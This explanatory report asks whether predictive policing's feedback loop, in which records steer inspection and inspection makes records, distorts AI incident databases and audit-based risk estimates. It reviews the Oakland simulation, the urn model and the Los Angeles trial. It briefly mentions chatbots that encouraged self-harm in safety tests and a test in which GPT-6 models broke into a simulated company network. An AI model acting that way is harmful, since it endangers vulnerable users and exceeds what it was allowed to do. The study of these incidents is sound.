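# Targeted auditing and biased AI incident data: does predictive policing's feedback loop carry over?

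## How does an AI incident become a risk estimate?

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did. A robotaxi hitting a cyclist is an incident, and so is a voice-cloning scam that a bank clerk stops just before the money is sent. Several organisations collect records of incidents, and regulators, insurers and researchers study them for signs of which AI systems are dangerous and whether the danger is growing. An incident record is an entry in a database, a company's log or a regulator's file. It exists only because somebody noticed an event, connected it with AI and wrote it down, and many incidents are never recorded.

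Sources define "incident" differently. The AI Incident Database, one of the best-known public collections, includes any alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system played a meaningful part (Atherton and McGregor, 2026, *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*). The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, uses "incident" for events that led to harm and "hazard" for events that plausibly could. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) counts near misses as incidents too, in line with the wider safety literature.

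Auditors and monitors search for incidents. An audit is a bounded examination of a system by outside researchers, a regulator or the developer's own staff. In monitoring, a person or a program checks the system continuously while people use it. The inspection rate is the share of a system's activity that auditors or monitors examine. In a targeted audit, auditors choose a system because they suspect a problem, because it is prominent or because they can easily access it. In a random audit, they choose a system by chance, with a known probability.

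A discovered incident is on record because an inspector was looking at that system. In 2025, for example, safety testers put conversations about self-harm to chatbots and drew out responses that encouraged it or failed to discourage it. A reported incident is on record because a victim, user or bystander came forward, whether or not anyone was inspecting. In a lawsuit listed on OECD's *AIM* page in December 2026, for example, parents from eight US states allege that Google's Gemini tools harm their children's education. More inspection produces more discovered incidents even if the system's behavior hasn't changed, while reported incidents depend on what victims notice and whom they tell. Public databases mix the two kinds. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes a search of one database for chatbot conversations about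 self-harm in 2025. The twelve matches included three reports of safety tests and six individual cases.

### Where the records come from

The AI Incident Database (AIID) began with web searches. According to its *Initial Collection Methodology*, a research assistant searched Google for key words from an existing set of links, opened the promising results on the first three pages and added the relevant ones. The maintainers ask readers to treat the contents as "public incidents", meaning incidents notorious enough for press or research coverage.

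Contributors now submit material, and human editors turn it into entries. By mid-2026 the AI Incident Database had received 5,866 submissions, 4,932 of them from 123 named people. Mengesha and colleagues learned from correspondence that most contributors read an article about an incident and submit it. The work is very unevenly spread. The database's *About* page credits the lead editor, Daniel Atherton, with 902 new incidents, more than half of the total. By the end of July 2026 incident numbers had reached 1618, after 148 additions in three months.

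About fifteen of those 148, roughly a tenth of the quarter's growth, concern Kosovo and were added because one editor decided to look harder there. According to Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, reports of AI-manipulated media around the country's election prompted a closer look at the local press, then a search for earlier cases that outlets abroad had ignored. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as measures of frequency, because they "partly reflect what was researched and processed".

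The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) relies on software instead. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news platform called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then sort the AI-related groups into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. They classify a summary first and then the individual articles, and the group gets the most common label among its articles. The OECD gives both 10 and 30 as the average number of new entries a day. The higher figure fits the growth better. Mengesha and colleagues counted 14,530 entries in mid-2026 (9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards), and by early December the total was about 19,533. Some of that growth is duplication, because the software gathers articles about an event for only four days and is likely to file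 later coverage as a separate event.

AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) is a smaller, hand-curated repository. Anyone can propose an entry through its *Report an AI, algorithmic or automation incident or controversy* form, where AIAAIC says it is particularly interested in demonstrable harm and in cases where a system's opacity contributed to a backlash. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) drew 1,478 entries from AIAAIC, 1,200 from the AIID and 7,027 from AIM. Adding these figures would not give the number of distinct events, because the same incident can appear in all three.

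Some developers must also report incidents to governments. Under the EU AI Act, providers and deployers of "high-risk" systems must report serious incidents to national authorities, and providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" must report them to the EU AI Office. California's SB 53 and, from 2027, New York's RAISE Act bind only a handful of frontier developers and cover only catastrophic-scale harms, security breaches and loss of control. Mengesha and colleagues point out that neither state law requires public disclosure.

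### Six filters between event and entry

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that an incident must pass through to enter a public database: detection, attribution, recording, disclosure, capture and scope. The voice-cloning case involving a bank clerk, which Atherton and McGregor use as an example of near harm, shows how an incident can drop out at any of them.

The first step is detection, which happens here when a customer asks to send a large sum to a relative in sudden trouble and the clerk notices that something is wrong. Attribution is harder because, although the voice on the phone was synthetic, the customer may think of a clever mimic or a bad line, and the bank may file the case as ordinary telephone fraud. Recording requires a surviving trace, and unless somebody taped the call, the only one may be a short note in the bank's files. Disclosure requires someone with that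 trace to share it, but the bank gains little by publicizing that fraudsters target its customers, and the customer may be embarrassed.

If a local newspaper runs the story anyway, capture depends on whether an AIID contributor happens to read it, or whether Event Registry covers the newspaper and tags the story as being about AI. Finally, the case must fall within the database's scope. The AIID accepts a near harm if the source records both the chain of events and the intervention. Under the OECD's definitions, the same case looks more like a hazard, since no money was lost. In other respects, AIM's scope is broader than the AIID's. One of AIM's December 2026 incidents combines real cyberattacks on Canadian government services with a British test in which OpenAI's GPT-6 models broke into a simulated company network. The AIID by default excludes security demonstrations that harm nobody outside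 the test.

The losses multiply across the six filters. To use invented percentages, if an incident has a 70% chance of passing each filter, given that it passed the ones before, its chance of reaching the database is 0.7 to the sixth power, or about 12%. At 40% per filter, the chance is 0.4%, nearly thirty times lower. Mengesha and colleagues rank kinds of incident by how likely they are to be included, but give no numbers. Near the top they put a US chatbot whose shocking output goes viral and draws a company statement. Near the bottom they put a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people in certain postcodes, with no claimant who can afford to sue and no journalist writing about it.

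### From a count to a rate

For estimating risk, the six filters can be condensed into two factors:

expected records = exposure × incidents per unit of exposure × chance of being detected × chance of being logged and passed on

Exposure is the amount of use in which harm could occur, such as conversations, miles or decisions. The chance of detection covers two filters, detection and attribution. The last factor covers the other four, starting with the logging rate, which is the share of incidents for which the developer keeps a usable trace. With AI systems, logging can come before detection, because a monitor that reads stored conversations can detect only what the developer stored. The factors can still be multiplied if each chance is calculated among the incidents that passed the earlier steps.

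In another example with invented figures, two chatbots, A and B, have the same exposure and the same incident rate. A is famous and auditors test it often, while B is obscure.

| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Incidents per 10,000 conversations | 1 | 1 |
| Incidents | 100 | 100 |
| Chance of being detected | 50% | 10% |
| Chance of being logged and passed on | 40% | 20% |
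| Expected records | 20 | 2 |

An analyst who knows only the records and the number of conversations would estimate A's rate at 20 per million and B's at 2. Both estimates are far below the true rate of 100, and A looks ten times as dangerous as B. Even if B were five times as harmful as A, it would have only 10 expected records, half as many as A. Low counts are also more sensitive to chance. If B has two expected records and records arrive independently, the probability that it has none is about 14%. Atherton and McGregor caution that missing records are not evidence that a sector or country has no incidents, and they advise against presenting counts as comparative safety rates without a defensible measure of exposure and a clear account of coverage bias.

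The equation also assumes that one incident yields at most one record, which is often untrue. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, discuss the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. An editor can enter that as one incident or as one for every family, so two databases with the same facts can have different counts. The same problem arises with a language model that has millions of users, because even a rare error will affect thousands of them in nearly the same way.

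People still use the counts. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts AIM's entries into 14 themes and tracks media coverage of each over time. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* reclassifies AIID entries and finds that the share involving fraud and manipulation has grown since 2022. In insurance, *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) combines AIID entries with disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic into an index of incidents. It acknowledges that media attention affects the AIID series and that spending on detection affects the companies' figures. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compares 1,901 incidents with the risks that listed companies disclose to investors, and notes that the incident data overrepresent large, English-speaking firms. Forecasters who want a base rate for AI harm have few other sources. Demand for such estimates is likely to grow,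 since 95% of the 44 practitioners whom Mengesha and colleagues surveyed would use other people's estimates if the method was sound.

Selection bias is an error that arises because the recorded cases differ systematically from all cases. If the chance of detecting an incident never changed, every estimated level of risk would be wrong, but comparisons over time would still be valid after adjusting for exposure. However, the chance of detection changes with where inspectors look, and they may well use earlier records to decide where to look. That would create a feedback loop, because each inspection adds to the records that guide the next one. Critics have described such a loop in detail in predictive policing, in which software uses past police records to direct patrols. AI differs in at least one important way, since the developers under inspection keep the logs that inspectors read, so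 the logging rate may change along with the inspection rate. The question is whether the same loop occurs in AI incident and audit data and, if so, how badly it distorts risk estimates based on them.

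## How does the feedback loop in predictive policing work?

Predictive policing software forecasts crime from police records. Like AI incident databases, these records include both reported and discovered cases. Residents report some crimes by calling the police, and officers discover others while patrolling areas chosen using an earlier forecast.

PredPol, one of the largest US vendors of this software, took its method from seismology, on the theory that a crime sets off others nearby, as an earthquake sets off aftershocks. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) reports the objection that seismographs are everywhere and register an earthquake wherever it strikes, while police officers aren't everywhere and don't register crime wherever it happens.

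### PredPol in Oakland

The best-known test of the idea comes from a statistician and a political scientist, Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?* They could run PredPol's algorithm themselves because the company, unlike most of its competitors, had published it. The algorithm divides a city into squares, which measured 150 by 150 meters in the Oakland study, according to Isaac (2018), in *Human in the Loop*. For each square it computes

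predicted crime rate = background rate + the sum, over past crimes in the square, of θω × e^(−ω × time since the crime)

The background rate reflects how much crime the police have recorded in the square over the long run. Each past crime adds a temporary increase, where θ sets how many aftershocks to expect and ω sets how quickly the effect fades. The equation has no term for how much time officers spent in the square.

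Lum and Isaac applied the algorithm to drug crime in Oakland, California, because drug use is one of the few offenses that someone other than the police measures. They built a synthetic population, a list of imaginary residents whose age, gender, race, income and home location match the census. A 2011 national health survey gave the probability that a person with a given profile had used illegal drugs in the past year. They then randomly marked each imaginary resident as a user or non-user according to that probability, as Whitcher explains in *Quantifying Injustice*.

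Estimated drug use was fairly even across the city and varied mainly with population density. But in the police records, two largely non-white, low-income areas, one in West Oakland and one around International Boulevard, had about 200 times as many drug arrests as areas outside them. When Lum and Isaac ran the algorithm for every day of 2011, it flagged the squares that the records already overrepresented. *To predict and serve?* describes the software as "predicting future policing, not future crime". Black residents would have experienced targeted policing at about twice the rate of white residents, and people of other races at 1.5 times the white rate, although estimated drug use was about the same in all three groups.

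In that first simulation, biased records produced biased forecasts, but there was no feedback loop because the simulated patrols added nothing to the records. Lum and Isaac therefore ran a second simulation, in which they raised the number of observed crimes by 20% in every square the algorithm targeted and fed the additional crimes into the forecasts for the following days. They then tracked the ratio of predicted crime in targeted squares to predicted crime elsewhere. The ratio rose instead of following the same path as in the first simulation, which showed that the additional crimes affected later forecasts. The forecasts concentrated more and more of the city's drug crime in the targeted squares.

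Lum answered several objections from critics in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*. Some critics objected that PredPol does not forecast drug crime. Lum replied that the study used drug crime because of the health survey, and that the argument applies to any model that treats police records as an accurate measure of crime. Isaac later pointed to emails in which a PredPol lobbyist, selling to the San Francisco police, listed drug crime among the offenses the company could predict. Critics also objected that the baseline places drug users at home, though some use drugs elsewhere. Lum argued that most drug use happens indoors and that about 65% of the recorded incidents were for possession rather than dealing.

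The second objection affects the 200-fold gap but not the loop because, as Lum noted, extra discoveries in targeted squares would make even a perfectly representative set of records unrepresentative. The loop simulation has other weaknesses. The 20% is an assumption, and the deployment was hypothetical, as HRDAG's *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias* (2016) makes clear. The simulation also added a fixed percentage to crimes that were on record anyway, so it shows the direction the forecasts move but not where they end up.

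### Two areas and one officer

To find out where the process ends, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2018), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, reduced it to an urn of colored balls, a standard device in probability theory. A police precinct has one officer and two areas, A and B. The urn starts with red balls for the crimes already on record in A and black balls for those in B. Every day has three steps:

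1. The officer draws a ball at random, puts it back, and patrols A if it was red or B if it was black.
2. During the patrol, the officer discovers a crime with a probability equal to that area's true crime rate.
3. If the officer discovers a crime, another ball of the same color goes into the urn. Otherwise the urn stays as it was.

The share of red balls is therefore both A's share of recorded crime and the chance that A gets the next patrol. The goal is for each area's share of patrols to equal its share of crime.

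These assumptions favor the police. The officer has no prejudices and finds crime equally well in both areas. The only flaw is that nobody records anything in the area the officer didn't visit.

Suppose first that A and B have the same crime rate, so each should get half of the patrols. Ensign and colleagues show that the share of red balls settles in the long run at a random value. This value follows a beta distribution, one of a family of probability curves between 0 and 1, and the starting numbers of red and black balls set the curve's shape. If the urn starts with one ball of each color, every long-run share from 0% to 100% is equally likely, and a few chance discoveries early on determine the outcome. If it starts with 80 red balls and 20 black ones, the old records determine the outcome, and the long-run share will probably be within a few percentage points of 80%. Further patrols never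 correct the error, because each area yields discoveries in proportion to the patrols it gets, as the records predict.

This is a feedback loop, but it usually leaves some patrols in both areas. A runaway loop, which ends with nearly all inspection in one place, occurs when the crime rates differ. In an example from Ensign and colleagues, a patrol has a 10% chance of discovering a crime in A and an 11% chance in B. A's correct share of patrols is 10/21, or 47.6%, but in the model its share goes to zero. The result is the same for any starting set of balls and any difference in crime rates.

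Each black ball is as likely to be drawn as each red one, but drawing it is 10% more likely to add another ball of the same color. The number of black balls therefore grows at a slightly higher compound rate, and given enough time almost all the balls are black.

"Enough time" can be very long, though. Janson (2024) proves in *Almost sure and moment convergence for triangular Pólya urns* that the slower color in such an urn keeps growing, roughly as n^(slower rate ÷ faster rate) after n draws. With rates of 10% and 11%, A's balls grow as n^(10/11) while the total grows as n, so A's share shrinks as n^(−1/11). Once the share is small, halving it takes 2^11, or 2,048, times as many days. An area with 4% of the patrols after one year would need about two thousand years to fall to 2%. The runaway result for nearly equal areas is mathematically correct, but it would take too long for any police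 department to see it. Larger differences in crime rates produce it much faster. If one area had twice the crime rate of the other, each halving would take only four times as many days.

### What happens when residents report crimes too

Real police records also include calls from residents, which come in whether or not an officer is nearby. Ensign and colleagues add them to the urn with a weight w between 0 and 1, and give discovered crimes the remaining weight, 1 − w. If A's crime rate is a, B's higher rate is b, and A currently gets a share x of the patrols, the average daily additions to the urn are:

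- for A, w × a from reports and (1 − w) × a × x from patrols
- for B, w × b from reports and (1 − w) × b × (1 − x) from patrols

The urn settles where A's share of the new balls equals its share of the balls already there. Solving for x gives the limiting share:

x = (1 + k)/2 − √[((1 + k)/2)² − s × k]

Here s is A's correct share, a/(a + b), and k is the ratio of weighted reports to the weighted gap in discoveries: k = w(a + b) / [(1 − w)(b − a)]. When k is large, reports dominate and x is close to s. With no reports, k and x are both zero.

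Ensign and colleagues do not work the formula through for 10% and 11%. The shares in this table are a new calculation from it.

| Weight on reports (w) | k | Reports' share of new balls | A's long-run share of patrols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports only | – | 100% | 47.6% (correct) |
| 1/2 | 21 | 67% | 46.4% |
| 1/10 | 2.33 | 18% | 37.6% |
| 1/100 | 0.21 | 2% | 9.0% |
| No reports | 0 | 0% | 0% |

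Even a modest flow of reports prevents the runaway. When reports make up 18% of the new balls, A loses about a fifth of its proper share rather than all of it. If the two areas have equal crime rates, any flow of reports, however small, eventually brings the split to 50–50 and removes the random lock-in. The distortion grows with the difference between the areas. With crime rates of 10% in A and 30% in B and a weight of one half, A should get 25% of the patrols but gets 17.7%. Ensign and colleagues point out that this is awkward, since departments want forecasts precisely because crime rates differ.

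The table is based on the doubtful assumption that residents of both areas report crimes equally reliably. Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021), in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, simulated a forecasting system for Bogotá that used victims' reports and no patrol data, with reporting rates from a survey covering the city's 19 urban districts. Differences in reporting alone shifted predicted hotspots away from districts with high crime and low reporting, toward districts where victims reported more.

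Reports can stop the loop from running away and still send patrols to the wrong places if residents of one area report a smaller share of crimes. The urn formula can account for this. Suppose that A's residents report crimes at half the rate of B's, while the true crime rates are still 10% and 11% and the weight is still one half. A's long-run share of patrols then falls from 46.4% to 29.9%. Most of that drop comes from the lower reporting rate rather than the loop, since A would get only 31.3% if the system used reports alone.

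### Simulations with city data

Ensign and colleagues also ran the urn model with Lum and Isaac's Oakland data. They took the two areas with the most recorded drug incidents and started the urn with 609 balls for the first and 379 for the second. New balls arrived according to estimated daily drug use, 3.69 incidents in the first area and 2.82 in the second, so the first area's correct share was 56.7%. They gave every ball a 1% chance of disappearing each day to imitate PredPol's limited memory.

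In 1,000 runs of a 1,000-day simulation, the urn that used only discovered crimes came to send 100% of patrols to the first area. The same happened when that area was paired with a randomly chosen one that had only seven recorded incidents but nearly two-thirds as much estimated drug use. When reported and discovered crimes had equal weight, the urn settled much closer to the correct share but still missed it. For the first pair, the formula gives a limit of 59.9%, about three points above the correct share.

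The short memory probably speeds up the loop, because new discoveries do not have to outweigh a growing stock of old ones. Ensign and colleagues report similar results without the short memory, though Janson's growth law implies that convergence is then slower.

Ensign and colleagues also tested PredPol's actual algorithm. They retrained it every simulated day on the previous 180 days of incidents and sent the officer to each area with a probability proportional to its predicted rate. In 300 one-year runs, the split of patrols fluctuated wildly and did not settle at the correct share. The forecasts were therefore unreliable, but this is weaker evidence of a runaway loop than the urn model provides.

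A larger simulation of Baltimore by Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, also found mixed results. They used real crime records and distributed 40 or 400 officers across the city's neighborhoods for 300 days. In half of their eight scenarios, the forecasts used only crimes that the simulated officers detected. In the other half, residents also reported 40% of all crimes. With PredPol, patrols became more unevenly distributed relative to crime in all eight scenarios. Hotspot mapping, which looks for clusters of past crimes, had the same problem in six scenarios with one month of data and in three with a longer history.

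However, the bias sometimes shrank for a while, because the real pattern of crime shifted and reports drew officers to new areas. When PredPol used records of all crimes rather than only aggravated assaults, patrols unexpectedly drifted toward white neighborhoods in most scenarios. PredPol was also fairer and more accurate than hotspot mapping on average, even though its bias tended to grow faster. The simulation treats the recorded crimes as if they were all the crimes in the city, so it counts any bias already in the records as part of the true pattern of crime.

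### Conditions for a runaway loop

The urn runs away because of five features, and changing any one of them can weaken or stop the loop.

1. Records steer inspection. The officer goes where the recorded crimes are. If the officer tossed a fair coin every morning instead, the records of two equally crime-ridden areas would even out. The steering doesn't require sophisticated software, as the Baltimore results for hotspot mapping show, and a police chief with a map and some pins could do it too.

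2. Inspection makes the records. An area without a patrol adds nothing to the urn, so nobody finds out that the records are wrong about it. *Fair Algorithms for Learning in Allocation Problems* (2018) calls this "censored" feedback and compares it to lending, where a bank never learns whether the applicants it turned down would have repaid.

3. Few reports come from outside. Reports have to be scarce compared with discoveries, or the patrols will settle at some intermediate split. They also count as outside evidence only if they don't depend on patrols, and that is not guaranteed. Isaac cites a study of 26 large US cities in which a 10% increase in officers per head went with a 1.54% increase in the reporting rate for household larcenies.

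4. Nobody divides the counts by patrol effort. If an officer spends 90% of days in one of two equally crime-ridden areas, discoveries there will outnumber those in the other by nine to one, but discoveries per patrol will be the same. An analyst who knows where the officer went can therefore recover the true rates, provided that both areas get at least some patrols. The correction that Ensign and colleagues propose uses the same information.

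5. The areas do not react. In the urn, crime rates stay the same however often the officer visits. Vendors object that patrols are supposed to deter crime, and deterrence would reduce the number of discoveries in a heavily patrolled area. Hao, Mily and colleagues (2026), in *Crime hotspot dynamics in residential burglary models with police response*, model burglars who strike less often where there are more police, while the police follow crime data that reach them with a delay. When the delay is long enough, crime levels can oscillate and hotspots move, split and merge, with the patrols chasing them around the city instead of settling in one place.

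## Does the loop appear in real policing?

The loops in Oakland, Baltimore and the urn model were all simulated. There is much less evidence from police forces that used the software, partly because departments rarely release records of where their officers went. The best evidence comes from a randomized trial in Los Angeles, which measured crime and arrests rather than the loop itself.

### The Los Angeles trial

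Between November 2011 and January 2013, three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department (Foothill, North Hollywood and Southwest) tested the algorithm behind PredPol. Every day, the algorithm and a human crime analyst each produced a map of the division with 20 boxes about 150 meters across, and a random number determined which map the officers got. The maps looked alike, and the officers did not know there were two kinds. They spent their spare patrol time in the boxes, watching for burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles.

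*Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing* (Mohler, Short and colleagues, 2015) reported the effect on crime. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) examined whom the police arrested on the same days, and found no detectable difference in ethnic mix between analyst days and algorithm days. In the Southwest division, for example, Black people made up 66% of the arrests compared on analyst days and 67% on algorithm days. The total number of arrests in each division hardly changed either.

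Inside the boxes, arrests roughly doubled when the algorithm chose the locations, but so did recorded crime, or more than doubled:

| Division | Arrests in boxes (analyst → algorithm) | Recorded crimes in boxes (analyst → algorithm) | Arrests per 100 crimes (analyst → algorithm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 33 → 61 | 221 → 714 | 14.9 → 8.5 |
| North Hollywood | 34 → 57 | 485 → 1,021 | 7.0 → 5.6 |
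| Southwest | 102 → 208 | 993 → 1,937 | 10.3 → 10.7 |

The North Hollywood figures are adjusted for its smaller number of algorithm days. Only Foothill's fall in arrests per crime is statistically significant. Brantingham and colleagues conclude that officers made more arrests in the algorithm's boxes because more crime happened there.

The ethnicity result is firmer for whole divisions than for the boxes, because the boxes accounted for only 3% of all arrests on analyst days and 6% on algorithm days. Within the boxes, the Black share of arrests was higher on algorithm days in Foothill (15% against 6%) and Southwest (76% against 70%), and the same in North Hollywood. Chance could easily produce such differences, since the Foothill percentages represent nine people on algorithm days and two on analyst days. But with numbers this small, the comparison could also miss a real effect of moderate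 size.

Brantingham and colleagues divided arrests by recorded crimes, which is also an awkward way to detect a feedback loop. If a patrol uncovers crimes and makes arrests for them, both numbers go up and the ratio may not change. Dividing the number of crimes discovered by the amount of patrolling would reveal a loop, and officers in Los Angeles did log their minutes in the boxes.

Tests of maps that officers did not have suggest that discovery by patrols was not the main reason for the higher crime counts in the algorithm's boxes. In two divisions of the police in Kent, England, officers never received the maps. In Southwest, Mohler and colleagues scored each map only on days when officers did not have it. The algorithm's boxes still captured 1.4 to 2.2 times as much crime as the analysts' boxes. The ratio in Foothill was higher, at 3.2, but Foothill had no such test, and the arrest study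 counted all types of crime, not only the three that the algorithm forecast.

Both papers come from people with a financial interest in the answer. A note on the first page of the published arrest study identifies Brantingham and Mohler as co-founders and directors of PredPol. In the 2015 paper, Mohler and colleagues disclose that five of the seven authors held stock in the company. The other two worked for the police forces in the trials. Randomization makes it hard to bias such a comparison, and the published counts let anyone recalculate the ratios, but the authors still chose which outcomes to compare. Another study led by a PredPol founder was less favorable to the software. According to the news organization The Markup, it estimated that the software would have given Latino residents of Indianapolis two to four times as much patrolling as white residents. That study simulated patrols,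 whereas the Los Angeles study counted real arrests.

### Why the trial could not detect a long-run loop

To detect a long-run loop, a trial would have to keep separate records for algorithm days and analyst days, so that each method built up its own history. In Los Angeles, the two kinds of day alternated at random in the same streets, and crime reports from both went into a single database. Each morning the software re-estimated its forecast from the previous 365 days of reports, whichever map the officers had followed. An extra crime discovered on an algorithm day could therefore influence later maps of both kinds, and comparing the two would miss much of its effect.

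The trial was also short compared with the period covered by the records the software used. It lasted 172 days in Foothill, 167 in North Hollywood and 239 in Southwest. Even on the last day, more than half of the records used for the forecasts in Foothill and North Hollywood dated from before the trial.

Moreover, the trial compared one form of targeting with another. The analysts chose their boxes from crime maps and police intelligence, so their choices may have created a feedback loop too. The Baltimore simulation supports this. When Semsar and colleagues compared each racial group's share of patrols with its share of crime, the gap between Black and white neighborhoods widened over time in six of eight scenarios with PredPol. It also widened in six with ordinary hot-spot mapping based on a long crime history, and in four with mapping based on the past month. If both methods have the problem,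 a trial that compares them may find little difference.

The ethnic mix of arrests is also not a reliable sign of a loop. In Baltimore, PredPol drifted toward white neighborhoods when it used records of all crimes. With records of aggravated assault, the neighborhoods that most often received too many patrols were Black, except for Downtown. A loop can also shift patrols between two areas with similar residents, which would not change the ethnic mix of arrests.

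Brantingham and colleagues note that they cannot tell from their study whether arrests were biased under both methods, and that stops and searches might have increased without leading to arrests. They also warn that "pessimism may be warranted" if a department bases its forecasts on arrests or on offenses that officers can choose to ignore.

### Crimes that the public reports

The Los Angeles forecasts used burglaries and thefts that mostly came to light because a victim called the police. Brantingham and colleagues argue that any self-reinforcement would therefore favor places where residents ask for help. This is a serious defense, because such reports stop the loop from running away in the urn model.

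PredPol had already made this argument against the Oakland study, and Lum replied in 2016 on HRDAG's website. She pointed out that the Oakland data were themselves crime reports, including incidents that led to no arrest. Her main argument was that reports are biased too, because police attention and residents' willingness to report vary across a city. Anyone who thinks crime reports would have solved the problem, she argued, has to believe that the police know about crimes equally everywhere but make arrests only in poor and minority neighborhoods.

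Lum's reply makes a stronger case for bias than for feedback. Drug offenses rarely have a victim who calls the police, so her Oakland records depended heavily on where officers went, while burglary records depend much less on patrol locations. Unequal reporting also distorts records, but that distortion grows only if patrols affect what gets reported or recorded.

They can do so in several ways. Officers decide how to classify a complaint, and Akpinar and colleagues cite documented cases of police discouraging victims from filing one. More officers may also encourage more reports. Isaac's figure for large cities, a 1.54% higher larceny reporting rate with 10% more officers, allows a rough calculation of how strong such a loop would be. Let r be the ratio of reports from two areas if the police treated them equally, and P the ratio of patrols they end up with. If patrols follow reports exactly,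 and the relationship between cities also holds between neighborhoods, then

P = r × P^0.16, which gives P = r^1.19

An area with twice the reports of another would get about 2.3 times the patrols. Two areas with equal reports would stay equal. On these assumptions, the loop exaggerates existing differences a little and then stops. If reports responded more strongly to patrols, the loop would exaggerate differences more, but it would run away only if reports rose at least in proportion to patrols.

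Unequal reporting before any patrol arrives may matter far more. In the Bogotá survey that Akpinar and colleagues used, the share of victims who went to the police ranged from 13% to 33% across districts. Usaquén had the highest victimization rate and the lowest reporting rate. The researchers simulated six years of crime and had the software pick the 50 worst square kilometers each day as hot spots. When the software was given only reported crimes, Usaquén got about a fifth of the hot spots it should have had. Kennedy, where 28% of victims reported, got 26% too many.

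A square in the low-reporting district of Rafael Uribe Uribe needed 2.7 times as much actual crime as one in Kennedy to qualify as a hot spot. The pattern did not follow district wealth. Usaquén is among the richest districts in Bogotá, and the districts with too many hot spots ranged from working-class to middle-class.

Dividing each district's forecast by its reporting rate, to correct for unreported crime, brought the number of hot spots per district closer to the truth. But the software often picked the wrong squares within a district, because a single multiplier cannot add back the particular crimes that nobody reported. A full correction would need a separate survey for every square.

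None of this is a feedback loop, because the simulation contained no patrols and the reporting rates stayed fixed. The survey measured unequal reporting in a real city, while the misplaced patrols are a simulated consequence of it. But the result undermines an argument that PredPol's chief executive, Brian MacDonald, made to The Markup, that if some neighborhoods received more patrol boxes, it was because their residents "were reporting crimes at a higher rate". A higher rate of reporting may reflect more crime or a larger share of victims reporting it.

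### Did officers follow the forecasts?

In every simulation of the loop, officers go where the software sends them, but many real officers may not have done so. The Markup analyzed 5.9 million PredPol forecasts for 38 US cities and counties from 2018 to 2021, which the company had left on an unprotected server. Its reporters asked police departments for the software's logs of when officers visited the predicted locations, and nearly all refused. Logs from Plainfield, New Jersey, show that officers responded to less than 2% of the forecasts, though the logs may be incomplete. The police in West Springfield, Massachusetts, said they had never passed the forecasts on to individual officers. In Los Angeles, the police commission's inspector general found that officers spent less than a minute at most of the locations, but more than an hour at some.

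The forecasts look much like what critics feared. In at least 32 of the 38 jurisdictions, the most targeted areas had a larger proportion of Black or Latino residents than the jurisdiction as a whole. In all 11 places that supplied detailed arrest data, the most targeted areas also had more arrests per resident. A feedback loop would produce these patterns, but so would software that correctly identified areas with more crime, or that reproduced an old bias without adding to it.

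If the loop is operating, arrests should also rise when the software sends patrols to an area, because the patrols would discover more crimes. The Markup found no strong correlation between forecasts and arrests, and the arrest rate in targeted areas was the same whether or not PredPol had forecast a crime there that day. Without patrol logs, it is unclear whether officers ignored the forecasts or followed them and found little.

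A field trial in Pittsburgh points to the second possibility, at least for some kinds of patrol. According to Akpinar and colleagues, 20,000 patrols of predicted hot spots led to four arrests. In the Baltimore simulation, a single officer assigned to a neighborhood had a 50% chance of detecting each crime there, and three officers had an 88% chance. Arrests may undercount detected crimes, since an officer can record an offense without arresting anyone. But the gap is so wide that the simulated loops probably run faster than real ones based on burglary or assault would.

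Drug crime is different, because officers who look for it can usually find some. PredPol advised departments to leave it out for that reason, but The Markup found that some did not. In Piscataway, New Jersey, the software made nearly 9,600 forecasts of drug-related offenses. This setting is closest to the Oakland simulation, so a real loop is most likely here. However, Piscataway's police chief called the software "a useless tool", and nobody has published the patrol and crime records that would reveal a loop.

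It may be too late to run a better test of PredPol. The R Street Institute, a US think tank, reports that Los Angeles dropped the software in 2020 and that another company, SoundThinking, later took over the vendor's clients. The institute also cites a 2024 review of place-based forecasting that screened 161 studies and found only six randomized field studies that accounted for crime moving elsewhere.

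### Proved, observed and assumed

The link in the loop best supported by field evidence is that police activity shapes police records. *Selection Bias and Racial Disparities in Police Use of Force* uses differences in how readily officers in Chicago and Seattle make arrests to estimate the wider group of people who could have been arrested, including those who were not. Black civilians made up 56% of those arrested but about 49% of this wider group. The gap is modest, and it concerns whom officers arrest rather than where a forecast sends them.

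There is also some evidence that patrols deter crime, which would weaken the loop. In the Los Angeles trial, on days when the algorithm chose the patrol areas, crime fell by an average of 7.4% at the usual level of patrolling. The Pittsburgh trial found larger drops in serious violence, while a trial in Shreveport, Louisiana, found no meaningful effect on property crime. The Oakland, Bogotá and Baltimore simulations all leave out deterrence.

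| Part of the loop | In models | In the field |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts decide where officers go | Assumed | Seen in the Los Angeles trial; weak or undocumented in most other places |
| Patrols add crimes to the records | Assumed, often at a high rate | Plausible for drug crime; apparently weak for crimes that victims report |
| Added records attract more patrols | Proved for the urn; simulated with PredPol's algorithm | Not measured |
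| Nearly all patrols end up in one area | Proved for the urn if nobody reports crimes and crime rates differ | Not observed |
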